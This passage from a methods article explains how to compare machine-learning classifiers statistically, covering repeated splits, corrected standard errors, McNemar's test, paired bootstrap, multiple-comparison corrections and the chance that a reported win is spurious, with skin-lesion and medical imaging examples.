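More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. Bouthillier and colleagues averaged up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights. Even on the task where this helped most, the average was only as precise as an average of two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. When they varied everything except that search, averaging 100 runs was as precise as averaging between two and 100 fully varied runs, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 when the search varied too.

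A researcher who has time for five training runs should therefore usually train on five splits, with a new seed for each, instead of using five seeds on one split. The results don't separate the variation due to seeds from the variation due to splits, but a claim about a method has to allow for both.

### The probability that one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging methods by P(A > B), the probability that method A scores higher than method B in a single run. The researcher trains both methods on the same series of splits, counts the share that A wins, and computes a bootstrap interval for that share. To accept A as better, they require two things:

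- The lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
- The upper end is above 0.75, so the data are compatible with a meaningful advantage.

They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks. The number of paired runs needed is

N ≥ ( (z_α + z_β) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)) )²

where γ is the threshold, and z_α and z_β are both 1.645 if the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real advantage. With γ = 0.75, this gives 29 runs. A threshold of 0.6 would take 181.

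In simulations with 50 runs per method, this criterion missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements and raised false alarms about 5% of the time. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% and raised false alarms about 10% of the time.

The threshold is hard to meet with the gains that most papers report. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation s and vary independently, A wins 75% of the time when its true lead is 0.95 × s. If s is 2.2 points across splits, that lead is 2.1 points. When both methods are tested on the same splits, A needs a smaller lead, only 0.67 times the standard deviation of the paired differences.

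Counting wins also doesn't measure their size. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, but BERT's average accuracy was 0.6 points higher because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn. Researchers might prefer XLM-RoBERTa if they can retrain after a failure and BERT if they get only one attempt, so a paper should report both the share of wins and the mean difference.

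### What repeated splits are worth

Researchers commonly repeat a split in one of two ways. K-fold cross-validation tests the model on every image exactly once. Repeated random splitting uses a new random division each time, so an image can be in several test sets or none.

Five-fold cross-validation already helps with rare classes, because it tests on all 115 dermatofibromas. If the five networks together recognized 80 of them, the Wilson interval would run from 61% to 77%, compared with 49% to 84% for 16 of 23. (This treats the images as independent and the five networks as interchangeable.)

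Eve and colleagues measured how much precision additional splits add. For medical images, they used PatchCamelyon, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue with and without cancer. They set aside 244,912 images, enough to measure each network's true accuracy almost exactly. In one experiment, they drew 50 collections of 500 images and split each 20 times, with 400 images for training and tuning and 100 for testing. The difference between a network's test score and its true accuracy is its evaluation error. They averaged this error over the splits and calculated how large a single test set would need to be for equal precision.

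After 20 splits, the answer was 7.6 to 11.1 times as large for four networks on the tissue images, and 6.1 to 11.1 times as large for three language models on the reviews. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the best result on tissue images runs from 7.9 to 16.7. Repeating five-fold cross-validation four times gave gains similar to those from 20 random splits.

A gain above five may seem impossible, since the whole collection is only five times as large as one test set. It occurs because networks trained on different images make different mistakes, so testing another network on the same image adds information about the method. If t is the share of images used for testing and c is the correlation between two networks' errors on the same image, the gain from K splits is approximately

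K / (1 + (K − 1) × t × c)

If t = 0.2 and the networks always make the same mistakes (c = 1), 20 splits give a gain of 4.2, and the gain cannot exceed 5 however many splits are used. If c is 0.4 instead, 20 splits give a gain of 7.9. Researchers can estimate c from the first three to five splits and stop if more splits would add little.

The networks in this experiment were trained on only 400 images. Networks trained on 8,000 images from HAM10000 probably misclassify the same lesions more often, so a gain of about four is a safer guess. That would reduce the test-image uncertainty in the example's macro recall from ± 4.0 to about ± 2.0 points. The experiment also used classes of equal size, so it is not direct evidence about macro recall with very rare classes.

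These gains apply only to evaluation noise, the error from testing on a limited number of images. They exclude training instability, the differences in true quality between networks trained on different images or with different seeds, which Eve and colleagues removed by subtracting each network's true score. Repeated splits average out some of this instability, but they all draw their training images from the same collection. If the 115 dermatofibromas in HAM10000 are unusual, every network learns from unusual examples.

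In a simulated prediction task, Eve and colleagues also compared 20 training runs on 20 splits with 20 runs on one split. The standard deviation of the average evaluation error was 1.7 to 2.0 times as large with one split as with 20.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

The usual standard error of a mean, s/√K, assumes that the K scores are independent, but scores from overlapping splits are not. Two random 80/20 splits share about 20% of their test images and 80% of their training images, and many of one network's training images are test images for the other. In five-fold cross-validation the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets still share 75% of their images.

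Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. They approximated the correlation between two splits' scores by the test share, n_test / (n_test + n_train). The standard error then becomes

SE = s × √( 1/K + n_test / n_train )

The naive standard error has only 1/K under the square root, where K is the number of splits. The corrected one adds the ratio of test to training set size. With five 80/20 splits, the sum is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the corrected standard error is √(0.45/0.20) = 1.5 times the naive one.

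Suppose the example method has macro recalls of 76.2%, 78.9%, 73.5%, 77.8% and 74.6% on five splits. (These values are also constructed.) The mean is 76.2% and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. The table shows the 95% intervals, and what they would be if more splits had the same mean and standard deviation:

| Splits | Naive interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 2.8 points | ± 4.1 points |
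| 10 | ± 1.6 points | ± 3.0 points |
| 20 | ± 1.0 points | ± 2.5 points |
| 100 | ± 0.4 points | ± 2.2 points |

As the number of repeated splits grows, the naive interval shrinks towards zero, which wrongly implies that reshuffling the same 10,015 images is enough to learn everything about the population. The corrected interval levels off at about ±2.2 points.

If a score is reported as "76.2 ± 2.2", where 2.2 is the standard deviation over splits, the 2.2 describes how much single scores vary. As with repeated runs, this is not a confidence interval for the mean. It also understates how much a score would vary between entirely new collections, because the splits all come from the same collection, and chance effects they share don't add to the differences between their scores.

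The correction is only an approximation, because the true correlation between results from different splits can differ from the share of data used for testing. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, although researchers also apply it to cross-validation folds. They also proved that no estimator of this variance that is linear or quadratic in the individual test errors is unbiased in general.

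Researchers can apply the same formula to the differences between two methods on shared splits. The result is cautious, as Eve and colleagues found on the tissue images. The table shows how often, in 50 small collections, one split or 20 splits put the truly better network ahead, and how often the corrected test on 20 splits found a significant difference in its favour:

| Networks | Training images | True gap | Right order, one split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant |
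|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 over DenseNet121 | 240 | 0.9 points | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2 over DenseNet121 | 400 | 0.3 points | 46% | 70% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 over WideResNet | 400 | 3.6 points | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| MobileNetV2 over WideResNet | 640 | 4.0 points | 74% | 100% | 26% |

With 20 splits, the average was a much better guide to which network was ahead, but the test could rarely confirm a gap of even four points. In comparisons of each network with itself, the test gave false alarms less than 3% of the time on average, below the intended 5%.

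### Five folds of one skin-lesion network

Few skin-lesion papers print the result of every fold. One set of published results does so for a ResNet-50 trained on the MILK10k images with the original developers' code. The network chooses between 48 detailed diagnoses, which also belong to 11 broader categories:

| Fold | Accuracy, 48 diagnoses | Accuracy, 11 categories | Macro recall, 11 categories |
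|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 55.3% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 46.6% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 65.6% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 48.5% | 39.1% |

A study that used only one split would have reported an accuracy of 55.0% with fold 3 but 29.7% with fold 2. The standard deviation over the folds is 9.5 points. Each fold has about 1,048 test lesions, one fifth of the collection, so chance in the choice of test lesions would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

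The published tables don't show how the folds were made, but stratified folds are more likely than one fold for each of the five centres that contributed lesions to *MILK10k*. The scores for separating malignant from benign lesions imply that about 72% of the lesions in every fold are malignant, and five clinics would be unlikely to have such similar proportions.

The differences probably come from the networks. Fold 2 has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest macro recall, and fold 3 has the highest accuracy but the second-lowest macro recall. Basal cell carcinoma makes up almost half of the collection, so a network that predicts it more readily gains accuracy and may lose recall on rarer classes. The five networks seem to have different operating points, which a single split would not have shown.

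### The case for fixed splits

Single splits remain the norm. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, which reportedly found that fewer than 14% used cross-validation. One good reason for a fixed split is that when everyone tests on the same images, researchers can compare a new method with published scores without retraining the older ones. Another is that repeating the split 20 times means 20 training runs for every method, which may take too much computation for a large network.

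A fixed test set can also have its diagnoses kept hidden. ISIC publishes 5,240 MILK10k lesions for training but withholds the diagnoses of another 479 and scores predictions online. Nobody can train on those diagnoses, although repeated submissions could still reveal something about them. With repeated internal splits, the researcher has every diagnosis, and every image is used for training at some point.

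Bouthillier and colleagues agree that methods should be compared on equal terms, but object that a shared test set is still only a sample. A method that wins on it may lose on another sample from the same patients. The problem is severe for small classes. If the 479 hidden lesions had the same class proportions as the training data, about one would belong to "other malignant proliferations", yet that category counts for one eleventh of the benchmark's macro F1.

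Researchers can combine the two designs:

1. Set aside a fixed test set, preferably from another clinic, and don't use it for any decision.
2. Split the remaining images repeatedly into training, validation and test parts, with stratification and with each patient's or lesion's images together. Use the same splits for every method and a new seed for each split.
3. Tune each method within the training and validation parts. If repeating the search for every split costs too much, search once for each method and state this in the paper.
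4. Report the score on every split, the mean, and the corrected interval.
5. Score all the trained networks on the fixed test set, and report their mean and standard deviation with an interval that accounts for the limited number of test images.

The last step tests every network on the same images, so the differences between their scores come only from training. A large spread in these scores means the method is unstable. If the spread is large only on the internal splits, that suggests the test sets are small or uneven. This design still works with five splits if the budget allows only five training runs per method.

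## Comparing two methods on the same test images

Method A is the classifier behind the example matrix. If a newer method B classifies 20 more of the same 2,003 test images correctly, accuracy rises from 86.6% to 87.6%. The 95% intervals are 85.1% to 88.1% for A and 86.2% to 89.1% for B. Because the intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that B has shown no advantage.

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant at the 5% level, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, points out. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. But two equally wide intervals separate only when the scores differ by 3.9 times the standard error of either score, while a test on independent samples requires only 2.8 times. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals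 overlap came closest to a test at the 5% level. But this rule also assumes independent samples, and the scores of two classifiers tested on the same images are not independent.

### Why pairing helps

Some images, such as blurred photographs, are harder than others for both methods. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, writes each result as the sum of an overall mean, a method effect, an image effect and a remainder. Subtracting one method's result from the other's on the same image cancels the image effect, so the difference varies less than it would with two separate test sets.

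Testing two methods on the same images reduces the variance of the difference in their accuracy by an amount that depends on how often they succeed and fail together. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested models on original and altered versions of the same images. Pairing cut the variance of the change in accuracy to about a third of its unpaired value for digital corruptions, but only to 0.87 of that value on one of the other image sets.

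### McNemar's test

If both methods classify an image correctly, or both get it wrong, that image doesn't help decide which method is more accurate. McNemar's test therefore uses two counts, the b images that only B gets right (gained) and the c images that only A gets right (lost). If the methods are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

approximately follows a standard bell curve. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N ± 1.96 × SE, where N is the number of images and

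SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

The same net gain of 20 images can be weak or fairly strong evidence:

| | 110 gained, 90 lost | 50 gained, 30 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which only one method is right | 200 | 80 |
| Gain in accuracy | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| p-value, uncorrected | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| p-value, with continuity correction | 0.18 | 0.03 |

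A split of 110 to 90 is unremarkable in 200 coin tosses, but a split of 50 to 30 is unusual in 80. If the same accuracies had come from two separate test sets, the p-value would be 0.35.

The continuity correction subtracts one from the absolute value of b − c before dividing, which brings the result closer to that of an exact binomial calculation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against both the corrected and the exact test because their false-alarm rates are too low, which makes them miss real differences. Over 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2% instead of the intended 5%. They prefer the uncorrected test, whose rate never exceeded 5.4%, or the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and whose rate never exceeded 5%.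 In one of their examples, where seven children changed in one direction and one in the other, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so a paper should state which version it used.

Two accuracies give little information about significance without the counts of images that only one method got right. Methods with 1,735 and 1,755 correct images could disagree in this way on as few as 20 images or as many as 516, and the p-value could be anywhere from below 0.0001 to 0.38. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* measured how often pairs of networks were both right on 12 medical tasks. The median was 67% of images, but the middle half of the values ran from 47% to 83%, so a reader can't assume the median applies to another pair.

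*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of one model's accuracy. In the example, this rule of thumb would give a standard error of 0.76 points, close to the 0.71 points for the case with 200 disagreements. The rule may not hold for image classifiers, and two versions of the same network probably disagree less than those pairs do.

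McNemar's test also doesn't take into account which class each error belongs to. For this reason, *Think More or Look Again?* (2026), which compares ways of running a model on brain scans from 90 patients, 45 with each of two kinds of tumour, tests macro F1 as well as accuracy. Suppose one model recognizes all 45 tumours of the first kind and 20 of the second, while another recognizes 33 and 32. Both are right 65 times, so McNemar's test shows no difference, although the first model misses more than half of one class. Macro F1 is only 2.3 points lower for the first model, so the recalls for each class still show the problem most clearly.

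### A rise in macro recall from five images

Suppose that B's results differ from A's on only nine images, all from the two rarest classes. B correctly classifies four dermatofibromas and three vascular lesions that A misses, but misses one of each that A classifies correctly. This net gain of five images raises accuracy by 0.25 points but macro recall by 2.9 points, from 76.2% to 79.1%.

For class k, with n_k images, b_k gained and c_k lost, the variance of the difference in recall is

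V_k = ( b_k + c_k − (b_k − c_k)²/n_k ) / n_k²

As with the macro recall of a single model, the variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

SE = (1/K) × √( Σ V_k )

In the example, only the two rare classes contribute:

| Class | Images | Gained | Lost | Change in recall | V_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | 23 | 4 | 1 | +13.0 points | 0.0087 |
| Vascular lesion | 28 | 3 | 1 | +7.1 points | 0.0049 |
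| The other five | 1,952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard error is √0.0136 / 7, or 1.67 points, and the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 6.2 points. Pairing narrows the margin considerably, to ± 3.3 points from the ± 5.3 that would result from treating the two scores as independent, but the interval still includes zero, so the result does not establish a gain. If B had missed two of its four newly recognized dermatofibromas, the rise would have been 1.6 points.

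The bell curve is a rough approximation when the methods differ in correctness on only nine images. A permutation test avoids it by randomly swapping the two methods' results on each image and checking how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Only swaps on those nine images affect the difference in macro recall, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. In 72 of them, macro recall differs by at least 2.9 points in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.14, compared with 0.08 from the bell curve.

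The two methods are also unlikely to agree on all of the other 1,952 images. If B gained 30 moles, ten melanomas, ten benign keratoses, three basal cell carcinomas and three actinic keratoses, and lost the same number of each, macro recall would still rise by 2.9 points, but the interval would widen to between −0.7 and 6.5. The evidence would be weaker still if several images showed the same lesion, since four gained dermatofibroma images might then show only two lesions.

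### The paired bootstrap

Precision and F1 again have no equally simple formula. Even an image that both methods get wrong can affect their scores differently, for example if A calls a melanoma a mole and B calls it a benign keratosis. The paired bootstrap works for these scores and for recall. The steps are the same as in the bootstrap for one model, except that the researcher scores both methods on each set of drawn images and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

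McNemar's test and the class formula above both treat every image as independent, so a paired bootstrap that resamples whole lesions or patients is safer for HAM10000. It scores both methods on the same resample, because drawing a separate one for each method would lose the benefit of pairing.

*Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* uses McNemar's test for accuracy and the paired bootstrap for macro F1 and other scores. It applies both to the predictions from five-fold cross-validation, because a test on only five pairs of fold scores has little power. This makes good use of the images but, like any bootstrap over images alone, does not account for variation between training runs.

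### Two models or two methods

Whether that omission matters depends on the claim, which may be about finished classifiers or about the methods that train them. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives an example of each. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs to know which finished classifier is better. If a company sells a mail program that learns to recognize each user's junk mail, it needs to know which learning method is better, because the program will train again for every user.

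| Claim | What could have turned out differently | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| This trained network is more accurate than that one | Test images | McNemar's test |
| It has higher macro recall, precision or F1 | Test images | Paired bootstrap or permutation test |
| This training method is better than that one for such images | Test images, seeds and training images | Two-level bootstrap over runs, or the corrected test over splits |
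| This method is better across many tasks | The choice of tasks | Wilcoxon or Friedman test over collections |

Most papers on new methods make the third claim but use a test for the first, if they run a test at all. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when researchers can train each method only once, but warns that it doesn't account for variation from the choice of training images or the randomness of training. When they can train each method ten times, Dietterich slightly prefers five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation. On HAM10000, that would leave only about 57 dermatofibromas for each training run, so the corrected test over 80/20 splits seems a better fit.

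Pooling the predictions from several runs on one test set can make the p-value too small, because the runs share the same images. Suppose five runs of each method on the 2,003 images give 550 gains and 450 losses in total, the same proportions as 110 and 90. McNemar's test on the pooled counts gives a p-value of 0.002. If the methods disagree on the same images in every run, the correct p-value is still 0.16.

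Instead, the researcher can average over the runs first. If B classifies an image correctly in four of five runs and A in two of five, the difference for that image is 0.4. Let s_k be the standard deviation of these differences within class k. The standard error of the difference in macro recall is then (1/K) × √(Σ s_k²/n_k), which reduces to the earlier formula when each method has one run. Averaging removes much of the noise from images whose classification changes between runs. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference between two language models falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

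This standard error is adequate if the runs differ only in which individual images they get wrong. If some runs are better overall than others, the two-level bootstrap is necessary.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict rule for comparing two methods run with the same seeds. A gain counts only if a bootstrap interval over the seeds lies above zero and a test that randomly flips the signs of the paired differences has a p-value below 0.05. Du trained a text classifier with and without two changes to its training. With three seeds, the mean gain was 1.03 points, and an ordinary unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003. The sign-flip test gave 0.24, so the gain did not count under the rule.

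The experiment doesn't establish Du's view that the t-test is too optimistic. A sign-flip test on three pairs can't give a p-value much below 0.25, so the rule would reject even a 20-point gain. In the control comparisons, both "methods" had identical settings and seeds, so every difference was exactly zero and the t-test couldn't produce a false positive. The rule prevents overclaiming, as Du intends, but with three seeds it can't distinguish real gains from chance differences.

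### When the comparison itself is unfair

A statistical test cannot correct for an unfair comparison with a baseline. The most common unfair comparison uses older methods' scores copied from earlier papers. Without those methods' predictions for each image, a paired test is impossible. The split may also differ, which can change a score by several points. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* gives a test of a classifier's F1 against a fixed benchmark value. Researchers sometimes use a published score as that value, which ignores roughly half of the uncertainty because the published score also came from a finite test set. Retraining the two or three strongest baselines on the new split is more informative than copying fifteen published scores.

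Unequal tuning alone can make one method look convincingly better than another. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compared two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 data sets. One version used a fixed setting, while the other's setting was chosen from nine values by cross-validation within the training data. The tuned version had a higher AUROC on ten data sets, the same on two and a lower one on two. The mean gain of about one and a half points was statistically significant. A new method could gain as much from tuning alone if it were compared with a method run on default settings. Both methods should therefore get the same number of trials on the validation set, and the paper should state that number.

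Processing the outputs of one method but not the other has a similar effect. Williams compared four classifiers that decide whether a mouse is visible in a video, scoring each by the log probability it assigned to the correct answer. Logistic regression beat a support vector machine with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Support vector machines are known to give poorly calibrated probabilities, and after Williams applied the same recalibration to all four classifiers, the comparison was no longer conclusive.

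An ensemble of five new networks should be compared with an ensemble of five older ones. If the new method also starts from a larger pretrained network, the researcher can train both the old and new methods with both the small and large networks to see how much each change contributes. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* trained its two main networks for endoscopic images under one protocol and on identical folds. Their accuracies were 92.12% and 91.70%, which an equivalence test with a margin of three percentage points found equivalent.

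A hospital choosing between two finished systems can reasonably ignore whether one is better because of its design or its pretraining, but it matters whether the advantage will last. A third network in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* had the highest accuracy on the test images, 95.5%, but lost 9.4 points when the researchers covered an inset that the endoscopy equipment adds to some pictures. Pairing doesn't guard against this, because the inset was in the same images for every network.

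### Many comparisons and the Holm correction

A paper that compares a new method with five baselines on four measures produces 20 p-values. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. Tests on the same images are related, so the true figure is lower but still far above 5%. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* describes repeatedly testing models on one test set and then reporting the best as a major source of false claims.

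The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons m. Holm's method is never less powerful and needs no additional assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Demšar compares three tuned versions of C4.5 with the untuned one:

| Tuned settings | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
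|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.016 | 0.017 | Yes |
| First only | 0.019 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Second only | 0.607 | 0.050 | No |

With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold would be 0.017 for all three comparisons, and only the first would be significant. The skin-lesion result with 50 gained and 30 lost images has a p-value of 0.025 without correction. If that were the smallest of three p-values, it would fail Holm's first step because it is above 0.017.

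A correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the researcher made, including any left out of the paper, and readers usually can't check whether any were. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing one main measure and one main baseline before testing. The claim that a method beats every baseline needs no correction if each comparison is significant by itself, because the claim fails if any one comparison does.

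### Results on several collections

When a paper claims that a method works across many tasks, each data set counts as one observation. Demšar advises against averaging accuracy over unrelated data sets, because a one-point difference in accuracy may not be comparable between easy and hard tasks, and one extreme result can dominate the mean.

For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher ranks the differences between the methods' scores on each data set by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and those of the losses separately. When C4.5 was compared with a tuned version of itself on 14 data sets, the sums were 93 for the tuned version's wins and 12 for its losses. With 14 data sets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the tuned version was significantly better. A sign test, which counts only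 wins, is weaker but doesn't require the sizes of the differences to be comparable.

For more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks them on every data set and checks whether their mean ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up test can identify which pairs differ. Comparing all pairs, as the Nemenyi test does, reduces statistical power. For the four versions of C4.5, the Nemenyi test required a gap of 1.25 in mean rank, and the largest gap was 1.18, so it found no significant differences. Holm's method found two by comparing the other versions only with the untuned one.

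*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) questions these follow-up tests because the gap in mean rank between two methods depends on which other methods are in the table. Adding a weak baseline can therefore change whether the two differ significantly. Comparing them directly with the Wilcoxon test, then applying Holm's correction, avoids this problem.

Skin-lesion papers rarely have enough collections for any of these tests. Even wins on five out of five collections would not reach significance, as with five seeds. Collections that share images, such as HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC data, don't count as independent observations. With two or three collections, a paper can do little more than show the paired interval for each.

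### Tests, intervals or Bayesian probabilities

Statisticians disagree about how to express the result of a comparison. Supporters of significance tests value them because they limit false alarms to a stated rate without requiring anyone to guess beforehand how good the methods are. Dietterich judged tests mainly by whether they kept to that rate. Critics object that a p-value doesn't give the size of a difference, and that with enough images even a trivial difference becomes significant. Readers also tend to misread a p-value of 0.16 as a 16% probability that the methods are equally good.

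A confidence interval for the difference shows how large the difference is and how precisely it has been estimated. André and colleagues take no position on whether confidence intervals are better than Bayesian ones, and studied confidence intervals because they are the most common and appear in regulatory guidelines. Many readers just check whether the interval contains zero, which treats it as a significance test. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this as a common misuse.

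Williams argues for Bayesian comparison, which gives the probability that one method is better, given the data and a starting assumption called a prior. The researcher also sets a zone of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. If at least 95% of the probability lies inside the zone, the methods are practically equivalent. If at least 95% lies beyond one end, one method is better. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Like the equivalence tests described earlier, this approach can support a claim that two methods perform equally well.

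With a prior that favours neither method, the probability that B is more accurate than A is about 92% when B gains 110 correct classifications and loses 90, and about 99% when it gains 50 and loses 30. If we treat differences of up to half a percentage point as negligible, the probability that B's advantage is large enough to matter is roughly 76% in the first case and 87% in the second. Both are below 95%, so even the second result, with a p-value of 0.03, doesn't establish that B's advantage is large enough to matter.

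The zone of practical equivalence needs as much scrutiny as a significance threshold. In one of Williams's examples, two systems judged 1,000 Danish–English sentence pairs. One system alone was right on 198 pairs, and the other alone was right on 159. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.045, but the Bayesian version was inconclusive, giving a 43% probability of practical equivalence. Its zone covered shares from 45% to 55% of the disagreements, which with 357 disagreements treats a gap of up to 3.6 points in accuracy as negligible. The same default would allow 1.0 points with 200 disagreements among the 2,003 skin images and 0.4 points with 80. Setting the zone directly in points of accuracy or macro recall keeps the allowed gap from changing with the number of disagreements.

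For a single pair of classifiers, a Bayesian analysis with a neutral prior gives nearly the same numbers as the usual frequentist formulas, so the choice between them mainly affects how the result is worded. The most useful single result to report is the interval for the paired difference, with the numbers of gained and lost images in each class next to it. Readers can use those counts to quickly compute McNemar's test or a Bayesian probability.

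## What a difference of one or two points supports

Few papers report how many images a new method gets right that the old one got wrong, and vice versa, so a reader who sees accuracies of 86% and 85% has to judge the difference without those counts. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* estimates how often chance could explain such a lead in papers from one conference, MICCAI 2023. It covers the conference's 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation (tracing an organ or tumour in an image). Two people independently extracted the figures from each paper.

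More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform other methods and printed the best scores in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance. In the classification papers, the median accuracy gap between the two best methods was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so the best method typically classified about five more images correctly than the second best.

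Other surveys found similar practices. Christodoulou, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, found a confidence interval in only one of 221 segmentation papers. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, which covers journals with an impact factor of at least 15, found that 54% of 1,875 studies comparing models did not clearly use a statistical test or report a confidence interval. Among the studies whose tests on cross-validation folds could be checked, the review judged that 97% had used an invalid test, so even a p-value in a high-impact journal may come from an invalid test.

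### The chance that the winner is not better

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* calls a claim false if the second-ranked method is in truth at least as accurate as the winner. To estimate the chance of this, a reader needs the test set size n, the accuracies a₁ of the winner and a₂ of the runner-up, and the share g of images that both methods get right. The images on which only one method is right then number

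x₁ = n(a₁ − g) for the winner and x₂ = n(a₂ − g) for the runner-up.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the corresponding shares in the whole population. The researchers describe what the test reveals about them with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one. It starts by treating all combinations as equally likely, and after the test it becomes

(p₁, p₂, rest) ~ Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2).

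The chance of a false claim is the probability that p₁ ≤ p₂. The researchers estimate it by drawing many random values from the distribution, but any spreadsheet can compute it directly. Because p₁/(p₁ + p₂) follows a beta distribution, the chance is the same as that of getting at least x₁ + 1 heads in x₁ + x₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose two methods have accuracies of 86% and 85% on the same 500 images, and both are right on 80% of them. The first method alone is then right on 30 images, and the second alone on 25. If the methods were equally accurate, each of these 55 images would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of at least 30 favoring the first would be about 30%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the counts are 240 and 200, and the chance of at least 240 favoring the first falls to 3%.

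Only 43 of the classification papers reported the accuracy of at least two methods together with the size of a separate test set. In 86% of them the estimated chance of a false claim was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%. (With 43 papers, the Wilson interval for the first figure runs from 73% to 93%.)

The chance that any one of these claims is false can't exceed 50%, because the method claimed to be better did score higher. The figures therefore don't mean that 86% of the claims are false. Someone who must choose between two equally expensive methods should choose the one with the higher score, even if the chance of a mistake is 30%. A published claim that one method is better needs stronger evidence.

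### The assumed agreement

The weak point is g, which papers almost never report. The researchers filled it in with the median of 67% from the experiments mentioned in the last section, and repeated the analysis with the quartiles (47% and 83%). The table shows how much depends on this choice when the accuracies are 86% and 85%:

| Both methods right on | Only one right, of 500 images | Chance of a false claim, 500 images | 4,000 images |
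|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (lowest possible) | 75 and 70 | 34% | 12% |
| 80% | 30 and 25 | 25% | 3% |
| 83% | 15 and 10 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 85% (highest possible) | 5 and 0 | 2% | below 0.1% |

The table omits the median of 67% because two methods that are right on 86% and 85% of the images must both be right on at least 71%. In such cases the researchers moved g to the nearest possible value. But at 71% the two methods never fail on the same image, which is implausible because some images are hard for both. The procedure is therefore too pessimistic for accurate classifiers.

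The procedure is too optimistic for inaccurate classifiers. If the accuracies are 61% and 60%, g can be at most 60%, and the procedure then assumes that the winner is right on every image the runner-up gets right. With 500 images, the estimated chance of a false claim is 2%, which is far too low for a lead of five images.

The paper estimates that a one-point gain needs at least 4,000 images, eight times the median test set. That estimate also depends on the methods' accuracies, and it fits methods that are about 74% accurate. For accuracies of 86% and 85%, bringing the chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 images if both methods classify the same 80% of images correctly, and about 7,800 if they agree as little as possible.

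The main finding holds despite this criticism. Even with g at 83%, a one-point lead on 500 images has a 16% chance of being false, and that chance falls below 5% only when agreement is nearly complete. But the exact figure of 86% deserves little weight, and the estimate can be far off for a single paper. Given only the accuracies of methods A and B from the last section (86.6% and 87.6% on 2,003 images), the procedure would give a 19% chance that B is not better. The actual counts gave 8% or 1%, depending on how often the two methods disagreed.

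The formula also covers only the luck of the test images. It leaves out training seeds, leakage and settings chosen on the test set, all of which can make a claim less secure. When Sanchez and colleagues added a seed spread of one point to this model, differences had to exceed three points (perhaps less on large test sets) before a claim was safe, and with fewer than 300 test images even six points were not enough. Their study extends the original analysis and does not dispute it. The original is still a preprint from May 2025 on DKFZ's *Publication and Citation* page. (DKFZ is the German Cancer Research Center, where several of the researchers work.)

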